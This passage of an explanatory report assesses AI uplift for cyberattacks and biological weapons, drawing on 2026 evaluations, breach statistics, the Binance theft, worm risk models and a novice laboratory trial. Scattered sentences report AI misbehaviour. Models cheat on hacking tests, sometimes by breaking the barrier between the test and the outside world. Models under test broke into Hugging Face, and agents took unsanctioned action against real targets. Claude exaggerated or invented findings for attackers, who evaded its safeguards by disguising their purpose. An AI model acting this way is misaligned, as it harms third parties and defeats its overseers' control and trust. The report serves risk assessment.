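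OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious security flaws that had only recently become public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI ran this test with the access it gives approved security testers, which is broader than an ordinary customer's. In tests led by experts, Astra built a complete attack on a well-protected browser and could then run commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

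The security company Irregular tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes results on simulated attacks and on real software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Real systems, "Easy" | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, "Medium" | 15% | 30% |
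| Real systems, "Hard" | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, "Elite" | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty labels only roughly predict how hard a challenge will be, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. The overall improvement is still large. Astra's successes on real systems included finding a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database program that would let an attacker run commands on the server.

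Irregular concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of Astra's attack on a browser. The two may have tested different products or meant different things by "hardened". Irregular switched off one of the browser's main protections for its test. With that protection on, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over the computer. In OpenAI's test, Astra got past that kind of protection.

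Most of OpenAI's published evidence concerns the first condition, finding and exploiting flaws. Its judgment that Astra can do this in "many" systems depends heavily on its own expert tests. But OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate, because the "Critical" rating required stronger safeguards, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it put them in place.

### Defenders, alarms and the cost of failure

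AISI's published ranges have no security staff watching the network and no software that blocks suspicious behaviour, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure a path to the target exists, which an attacker on a real network cannot assume. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

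Even a small risk of detection adds up over a long attack. Suppose that each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" had a 3% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the intruder out. A model capable of every step would finish undetected only 38% of the time, or about 3% of the time if the chance were 10% per step. The true figures could be better or worse for the attacker, depending on how many alarms defenders miss, how quickly they respond to the others, and how quiet the attacker's methods are.

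A failed attempt also hurts an attacker's chances more outside a test. Researchers reset the range's network each time, so a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A real company that notices the first attempt may close the way in. This matters less to a criminal who can move on to another company, so the range results are a better guide to attacks on many weak targets than to an attack on one strong target.

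Cheating by models makes the scores harder to interpret. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A model that takes a shortcut to the answer gets credit for a skill it hasn't shown. But the shortcut may itself involve breaking through a barrier, sometimes the one that separates the test from the outside world.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face. AISI has since disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. As evidence that AI agents can act against real targets, these incidents are better than any simulation. But two cases are too few to give a success rate, and neither test was designed to measure how well the agents would do against alert defenders.

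AISI is building ranges with active defences to measure this directly. For now, Irregular's evasion score is one of the few published clues. It rose by only one percentage point from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, while success on multi-stage attacks more than doubled.

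## How much harm AI-assisted cyberattacks do

Unlike AISI's simulated networks, real companies and governments have defenders. Attackers have been using AI agents against them since at least 2025. So far, most of the known harm has been stolen data and money. AI's share of that harm is hard to work out, because nobody can repeat a real attack without the AI and compare the results.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

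Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology, finance and chemical companies and government agencies, but got into only a few of them.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says it has foiled the first-ever AI-orchestrated cyber attack* reports that a person chose each target, then Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and reported back. Once a person had approved the next step, Claude helped to collect passwords and find data worth stealing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by disguising the work's purpose.

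That estimate measures effort rather than results. If it applied to working time, people would have had only 10% to 20% of the work left, so the same team could have run five to ten operations in the time one used to take. The real saving was probably smaller, because the attackers had to check Claude's findings. Claude often exaggerated them and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery.

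Some security researchers doubted the estimate. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that would let other companies check its account. These objections are good reasons to distrust the exact percentage, but weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign happened, since Anthropic could see what the attackers had asked Claude to do.

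Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for misuse related to hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that how well users organised the AI's work, rather than their technical skill, now separated the most dangerous from the rest. AI was certainly involved in these cases, but a count of banned accounts gives little indication of the damage done. Figures from victims usually give a better indication of damage but leave AI's involvement uncertain.

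### The rise of autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

The NCSC gave no figures but identified the software, so AI's role does not have to be inferred from the timing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model operate a set of hacking tools. Developers built them for organisations to test their own defences, but attackers combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found that the frameworks worked faster than people,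 searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run.

The most prominent framework is a Chinese program called Artex. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found such frameworks on 8,105 computers. The figure counts installations, some of which may belong to legitimate testers.

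Japan has more precise figures. Companies there must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*, a news agency report, gives the monthly totals, and the spring average is calculated from the overall total.

| Period in 2026 | Reports of breaches | Average per day |
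|---|---|---|
| April to June | About 170 a month | 6 |
| July | 212 | 7 |
| August | 235 | 8 |
| September | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 52 |

These totals count reports, not separate attacks. *Double Trouble*, an article on the Japanese website Nippon.com, explains that one attack on a cloud provider can expose the data of many companies, so a few such attacks could account for part of October's jump. The totals leave out financial and telecommunications firms, and most of the October breaches were fairly small, with 588 of the 830 affecting fewer than 100,000 people. Another count, which TRT Haber's *Financial Times* attributes to Japan's MM Research Institute, also rose sharply, but by a very different amount. It shows 193 incidents in the whole of October, up 138% on September.

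AI's role in most of these breaches is inferred. The strongest evidence comes from GMO Cybersecurity, which traced attacks to six servers that all used Artex. According to *Chinese AI Tool Likely Used in Cyberattacks on Japan Firms*, eight of the companies those servers targeted disclosed breaches in September and October. Even if all eight were among the 830 reports, they would make up only about 1%. The share of breaches that involved AI is probably much higher, since GMO investigated only some of the attacks, but nobody has published an estimate.

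AI alone also cannot explain why Japan suffered so much. The Korea Times' *Chinese AI tool behind cyberattacks in Japan* (2026) reports that Artex was available in many countries, yet GMO found that the attacks it studied were "almost exclusively targeting Japan". David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, estimates that Japan had about half as many reported cases per person as the United States from January to September, but 43% more in October. It would therefore be a mistake to project Japan's October figures onto the rest of the world.

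On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers were using AI tools to carry out several stages of an intrusion with little human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that the campaigns have targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. The warning describes a method of attack, not the number of victims.

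Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı* reports on a November notice in which the FBI found that Artex can cut the time between choosing a target and gaining privileged access to less than three hours. The FBI said attackers used Artex in October in an attack through the software supplier ConnectWise, which included attempts to log in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. Because these were only attempts, the number shows the scale of the effort, not the damage.

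AI's role in the best-known American breaches of the autumn is still only suspected. The New York Times reported that officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China used Artex to enter an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and Department of Agriculture systems. US agencies have not publicly confirmed China's involvement, and China denies it.

### Was the Binance theft an AI attack?

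On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The next day, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported that there was no evidence the hackers had used AI. Four days later Binance disclosed that the hackers had hijacked one of its AI tools.

The theft took months to prepare. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interview and Malicious Ad* (2026) describe four stages:

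1. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered program from an online advertisement. Binance replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues.
2. In September, another engineer had interviews with a company that did not exist, including a virtual meeting with its supposed chief executive. A coding exercise from the fake company infected the engineer's work computer.
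3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a program that emptied some of the wallets. The first batch of tokens left within four minutes, and the last transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the hijacked AI tool was the only new part of the hack. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* summarises his argument that the infected software, fake recruiter, malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions did not require a language model. The AI in this case belonged to the victim, whereas security experts usually worry about the attacker's AI.

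The theft adds $6.3 billion to a total for AI-assisted crime if any use of AI counts but, on the evidence so far, nothing if only the attackers' own AI counts. The most useful figure would be the uplift, or how much less they would have stolen without AI. Nobody can calculate that for this theft, because the attackers might have reached the two engineers' machines some other way.

The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that the FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking unit, for the attack on Binance. North Korea rejects the accusation. Thefts of more than a billion dollars happened before hackers hijacked Binance's internal AI tool. In February 2025, hackers stole $1.5 billion from Bybit, another exchange.

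The final loss is also smaller than $6.3 billion. Binance says it has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which leaves about $3.45 billion. It has promised to cover customers' losses.

The theft is still relevant to forecasts about AI despite Segal's argument. A company's agent needs access to files, accounts and other computers to be useful, and an intruder who takes it over may get the same access. If agents do more office work over the next five years, attackers will have more of them to hijack.

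Binance also says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If the October theft was the only attack that succeeded, Binance stopped 98% of them and still suffered the largest crypto theft on record. Against such a valuable target, AI could be dangerous just by making attempts cheaper.

### Finding, fixing and installing

When someone finds a flaw in widely used software, attackers and defenders begin a race. The maker has to write a fix, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it.

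AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes a British project that used AI to search government code and found hundreds of potential problems during its pilot. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that in late October AI helped discover two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. The flaws could in theory let an intruder control a web server without a password, so governments and companies had to work on urgent updates.

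AI can also help write the fix. But publishing a fix gives attackers a clue, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview turned published fixes into working exploits within hours.

AI helps least with installing fixes, because organisations still have to test each one and often shut a system down. Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at Immunefi, told The National that AI had made finding weaknesses cheap, "while fixing them still runs at human speed".

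If both times start when the fix is published, an organisation is exposed for:

days exposed = days to install the fix − days for attackers to build an exploit

If a company takes 30 days to install a fix and attackers take 20 to build an exploit, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. Even if the company halves its own time to 15 days, it is exposed for 14, which is longer than before either side had AI. A large increase in the number of fixes makes the delay worse, because a team that can install 100 a month but receives 150 falls another 50 behind every month.

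Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems while defenders have political ones, such as getting permission and money to replace an old system. Defenders also have more to lose from an AI system's mistakes, such as a defensive agent shutting down their company's payroll, whereas an attacker may not care if an agent crashes a stranger's server.

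However, the attacks of autumn 2026 rarely depended on this race. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses it saw were new. Attackers mostly used default or leaked passwords and badly configured services, which don't need a software fix. In these cases AI made up for a shortage of labour more than a shortage of skill. Such mistakes can go unnoticed for years because human intruders don't have time to check everything, but an agent can find them in minutes.

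The NCSC therefore judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its advice includes removing unnecessary services from the internet, protecting accounts with strong authentication, and limiting how many requests a user can make. Most of this advice is old, but the autumn's victims show that many organisations have not followed it.

The judgement also covers only attacks that the NCSC has seen. Current frameworks are noisy on a network and so easy to detect, but the agency warns that future ones may be quieter. Attacks that leave few traces are also less likely to appear in its evidence.

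A week later the NCSC had a new reason for concern, because two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. If criminals get models this capable, fixing new flaws quickly will matter more than it did in the autumn.

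### The risk of a worm

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, examine worms that lock, wipe or corrupt data. They chose this threat because worms probably caused the most expensive cyberattacks so far.

In their threat model, the main obstacle is obtaining an "elite exploit", which must work against widely used software, spread without anyone clicking on anything, and let the attacker run commands with high privileges. The experts and forecasters they consulted broadly agreed that obtaining one is much harder than the rest of the work, in many cases by a factor of ten or more.

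In 2017, attackers got such exploits without having to develop them, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools built by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Microsoft had published a fix for the main flaw the worms exploited two months before WannaCry appeared, but many organisations had not installed it.

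Both worms could have done more damage. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch, which stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions might have cost around $100 billion.

To estimate how much harm AI could add, the researchers multiplied the capability of different attackers, their willingness to release a worm and the likely damage. They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. The respondents compared a world with no further AI progress to one in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months.

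In the second world, the expected damage from the first major worm was about $1 billion to $10 billion a year higher. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cost at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of the expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

An expected loss is an average over many years, most of which might pass without a large worm. For example, an extra 5% chance each year of a worm that causes $100 billion in damage would add $5 billion to expected annual damage, even though 19 years out of 20 would have no such worm.

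The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- *The exploit is the main obstacle.* If writing the rest of the worm or releasing it without being caught is harder than it seems, AI would add less risk.
- *Enough people want to release one.* Individual hackers often released worms between 1998 and 2005, but states have carried out the recent major attacks. Respondents disagreed widely about how willing states would be to do it again.
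- *Anyone can use the AI without safeguards.* Respondents thought that safeguards on a private model, or a four-month head start for defenders, would reduce the risk. They disagreed about how much, and several doubted that four months would be long enough.

The median expert thought AI would reach the threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster thought 2029. Both forecasts predate Claude Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative. When they wrote the report, they did not think AI had reached the threshold, because no Mythos-level model was publicly available without strong safeguards. They describe their own figures as order-of-magnitude guides.

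### What separates costly crime from catastrophe

Large crimes can cost as much as a worm without disrupting nearly as many lives.

| Event | Estimated cost | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | More than $260 million in direct losses | One carmaker and its suppliers |
| WannaCry, 2017 | About $1 billion | Organisations in many countries |
| Binance theft, 2026 | $6.3 billion, of which $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted | One company |
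| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Ukraine, then companies worldwide |
| Worst-case worm | About $100 billion | Possibly organisations in most countries |

The Binance theft cost more than half as much as NotPetya, but one company bore the loss and could afford it, and customers were withdrawing money again within days. A worm can disable thousands of organisations at once, which then all need the same repair specialists, and a hospital's suppliers may have stopped working too. Unlike stolen money, wiped records can't be replaced without a backup.

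A $100 billion worm would roughly reach the financial threshold for catastrophe in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, even if it killed nobody. To kill many people, a cyberattack would probably have to disrupt hospitals, electricity or water for longer than staff could cope by hand. Hackers have tried to disrupt such services. The UK and EU members say Russia's security service attacked Poland's electricity grid in December 2025, and success could have cut off power to 500,000 people. In the United States, FBI and EPA officials reported that hackers had attacked water utilities in at least seven states since late July 2026, and that some attacks had degraded the utilities' operations.

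Most evidence that AI contributes to this kind of attack concerns preparation. PC Gamer's *This is not a theoretical risk—it is an active threat* quotes a joint warning from US agencies about attackers using AI-generated programs against Siemens industrial controllers. The agencies describe this activity as "reconnaissance and capability development". The NCSC thinks criminals will probably use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. The harm from such an attack would depend partly on whether operators can isolate the affected computers, restore their data and run essential equipment by hand.

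## Whether AI help lets more people make biological weapons

Unlike a cyberattack, a biological weapon requires laboratory work. AI models now outscore specialists on written questions about such work, but a trial in which 153 beginners attempted it found no clear benefit from using mid-2025 models.

### Three barriers

Righetti's (2025) GovAI report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, examines in detail the threat of "lone wolves" engineering a virus to start an epidemic. Lone wolves here are up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti chose them partly because they are among the attackers least able to succeed today, so AI could change their prospects the most. State programmes and well-funded groups would need a separate analysis.

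He identifies three technical barriers to such an attack. For each, he describes a test result that would show AI had lowered it.

| Barrier | Difficulty now | Result that would show AI had lowered it | Difficulty then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery: identifying a virus that would reliably cause an epidemic | Hard | Experts using AI produce a design that most of a panel of national security judges think could cause a pandemic | Medium |
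| Operations: getting materials and working for months without detection | Medium | In a randomised trial, AI helps science graduates write, within two weeks, an attack plan that judges score 7 out of 9 on average | Easy |
| Laboratory work: building the virus | Hard | In a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus of a set difficulty within three months by 10 percentage points | Medium |

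Righetti describes the evidence for both "hard" ratings as limited, and experts only partly agree on the ratings. Many of the experts he interviewed said that no single barrier stops every attempt, and that removing one would not make success certain. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Removing one barrier matters less when the remaining ones are strong.

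### Why the weakest step matters most

An agent that could use the internet as well as a person would help most with discovery and operations. It could compare hundreds of papers, draft a plan and place orders, though it would still face identity checks, and some companies screen DNA orders. A person would still have to do the physical part of operations, which includes receiving the deliveries and setting up a working laboratory without attracting attention.

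A calculation with invented numbers shows how online and physical steps combine. It divides an attack into four steps and multiplies their chances of success.

| | Finding information | Planning and suppliers | Laboratory work | The attack itself | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| AI helps online | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.027 |
| AI also helps in the laboratory | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.108 |

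Help with the online steps alone raises the chance from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 37. That would be a serious increase, but further online help could add little, because the overall chance would rise only to 1 in 20 even if AI made both online steps certain to succeed. Also raising the laboratory step's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4 would take the overall chance from 1 in 37 to about 1 in 9.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker tries each one once. In practice, an attacker can repeat a failed experiment, which would raise the chance of success in the laboratory. Success at one step may also depend on another, since a mistake in the plan can make the laboratory work impossible.

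### What models know

AISI also tests models' scientific knowledge with two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry. Each has more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set. AISI reports that models passed that score in early 2024 and by late 2025 exceeded it by up to 60%, which would be a score of about 61%.

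Models had an even larger lead on questions about why an experiment had gone wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biology versions of these questions, and the best models scored almost 90% higher. Other AI models mark the answers, and AISI is still working out how to check their marking. The questions also cover many techniques, which favours models because a specialist usually knows only a few very well.

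The Virology Capabilities Test is a similar test for work with viruses. Its questions cover laboratory methods and failed experiments, including knowledge that could be used for good or harm, but leave out explicitly hazardous material. OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team of virologists on this test in April 2025. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives results for 13 newer models. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly. Human experts scored 21.1%, while the Beam model scored 52% and tied for third place with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

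All 13 models also beat the experts' 31% on a related test about viruses and other organisms that cause disease in people. Their scores ranged from 48.3% to 61%, so this knowledge is no longer limited to one or two leading models. The top five scored within one percentage point of each other, so the test barely distinguishes the best models.

A person also has to be able to use the information a model provides. AISI studied this by asking non-experts to write instructions for a virology procedure. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI models as for those who used only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI. AISI tested some AI-written instructions in a laboratory and confirmed that they could work.

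These results are strong evidence that AI helps with the written part of the job, but weaker evidence about the whole job, or even about all the work done at a desk. By late 2025, AI agents could find the parts of a genetic design in online databases but struggled to assemble a complete design.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could attend a four-hour session every weekday at the laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

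The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers about biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

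The five tasks were measuring tiny amounts of liquid, keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus used in research, and measuring genetic material. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked.

The researchers' preregistered main question was how many people would complete the three middle tasks, which represent the core work of making a virus.

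| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Kept cells alive, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Kept cells alive, those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

On the main question, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's 6.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval corresponds to success rates from about 1.6% to 17%, so the trial ruled out a very large benefit from AI but not a doubling of the success rate.

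The result is imprecise because only nine people succeeded. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and took about six days less to succeed at keeping cells alive. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. But the steps build on one another and an early lead tends to persist, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

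The researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so the result is better treated as suggestive.

Amodei claimed that models in mid-2025 might have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. A doubling is within the range that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task, but a tripling is above it. Anthropic may have measured different skills, and people can improve more at planning than at practical work.

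### Why AI did not help more

Joining pieces of DNA was one of the hardest tasks, and the models often gave wrong answers about which pieces and materials to use. The AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

Inexperience probably made this worse. Beginners may not know what to ask or when to distrust a reply, whereas the experts who write benchmark questions know the right terms and can spot a bad answer. Four in ten people in the AI group never gave the models a picture of their work, though the models could analyze images.

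Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, and people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model.

People who used the models more did not do better at keeping cells alive. By contrast, AISI reports that in its internal studies, beginners completed difficult laboratory tasks with AI help, and heavier users were more likely to succeed. AISI gives no figures, and the heavier users might simply have been more determined. Given these conflicting findings, how much AI helps could depend heavily on the task and on how people use the model.

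The trial could make AI look either more or less dangerous than it is. Its participants had advantages a real beginner would lack: a fully equipped laboratory, free materials, no need to hide and no need to combine the tasks into a single project. But a real attacker could work for more than eight weeks, study at home and use better models. Hong and colleagues say their estimate may not be suitable as a worst case, partly because newer AI tools for biologists make fewer of the DNA errors that held people back.

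The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and advance registration and blind judging would have made it hard to favour a reassuring answer.

### Can a screen teach practical skill?

*Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that written instructions do not fully convey. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, is one of the main advocates of its importance. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that materials and published science are not enough to make biological weapons, because people learn much of the work from experienced colleagues in organisations that let staff share what they know.

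A good set of instructions might fail for at least three reasons. It may leave out details that every specialist takes for granted. It may also need adjusting to a new laboratory, which takes trial and error and some idea of what failure looks like. And some techniques, such as keeping samples free of contamination and avoiding infection, take practice.

Past attempts support the argument. Righetti cites an estimate that the cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. The cult failed several times to make biological weapons before it turned to a chemical one. State programmes cost from about $30 million in South Africa to $35 billion in the Soviet Union, though states wanted far more than a single attack. Most of this experience also predates modern laboratory tools, and Righetti notes that sources still disagree about how hard the work is.

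One reply is that AI models can now do some of what an experienced colleague does. They can explain instructions in simpler words, warn about common mistakes and suggest another approach when something fails. AISI tested models on questions that combined text with pictures a confused beginner might send, such as a photograph of a contaminated dish. In mid-2025, models outscored experts on these questions for the first time. Righetti expects that future models could watch live video of someone handling equipment and correct them as they work.

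The trial gives this reply some support. Keeping cells alive had seemed likely to depend on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the beginners managed it without AI, and videos may have taught them much of what they needed. Much of the trouble with joining DNA came from choosing the wrong pieces, a step people do at a desk. If such errors were an important cause of failure, a more accurate model could raise laboratory success rates without improving anyone's manual skill.

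That is a reason to doubt that tacit knowledge will keep stopping nearly everyone, but it does not show that a model can replace a mentor. Very few people in the trial completed the whole sequence, even though they had models that could discuss pictures and answer questions at any time.

Another reply is that an attacker could avoid the problem by having an AI agent direct laboratory robots or hire a commercial laboratory to do part of the work. Robots still need somebody to own, load and maintain them. A commercial laboratory has skilled staff, but they can ask what the work is for, and the company keeps records. In Righetti's terms, outsourcing would lower the laboratory barrier but raise the operations barrier. It would also make an agent's online skills more useful, so the risk would depend heavily on how carefully laboratories check their customers.

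People who already have the practical skill don't need a coach or a hired laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that all five cases involved working scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts but said it could not assert that the scientists intended harm, since the same research can lead to a vaccine.

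The cases provide no evidence that AI lets beginners make weapons. They suggest that counting new attackers could miss part of the danger, because AI might also let trained scientists do more. However, specialists may be overrepresented among the cases Anthropic finds, since their questions are more likely to look dangerous.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

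Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not the higher CB-2 threshold. The model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic had called its judgement of Mythos 5.1 somewhat uncertain.

The CB-1 judgement can be consistent with the trial, in which AI did not clearly help beginners. The trial used models that were more than a year older, and "could meaningfully help" is a lower standard than a measured increase in the number of people who succeed. A company can also, as a precaution, treat a model as having reached a threshold, because it might release several more models while waiting for proof from a laboratory trial.

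In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Its evidence included an exercise in which people with relevant expertise had 16 hours to work on a scenario with the model. One scenario concerned viruses that infect bacteria, and the other concerned rare-earth metals. The results, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, point in different directions:

- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in the time without the model.
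- Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5.
- No report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The model saved people a great deal of time in making plans, but graders thought those plans were unlikely to work. Anthropic found that the model relied on papers only superficially related to the problem and overestimated how new its ideas were. An expert might notice and correct these mistakes, so the low feasibility scores are more reassuring about the model replacing experts than about it helping them.

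Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but doubts that tests like these will give warning when a later model does. Anthropic makes an overall judgement from many results, without saying beforehand which scores would cross the threshold. If each model is only slightly better than the last, each can look acceptable by comparison. Somebody might then find a way round the remaining weaknesses, which could suddenly make the models much more useful without any warning in the scores.

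MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of Anthropic's previous assessment, points out that the assessment depended on tests that take a lot of human work. Such tests are closer to real research than automatic quizzes, but a company can run fewer of them, and their small samples leave more to judgement. Anthropic also changes what it measures. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the year's revisions. A revision can correct a poor definition, but it makes earlier and later judgements harder to compare.

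Announcing a pass mark in advance would answer part of Mowshowitz's objection. For example, Anthropic could say that it would count a model as having reached CB-2 if two reports scored at least 6 out of 10 for feasibility. The pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could see when a model reached it.

Another option is to track each barrier separately. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes warning levels below the top threshold, based on which bottlenecks AI has reduced. By the logic of the four-step calculation, a model that improved only the literature search would be less worrying than one that made laboratory work succeed four times as often, but a single overall score could hide that difference.

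### What a ten-point uplift would mean

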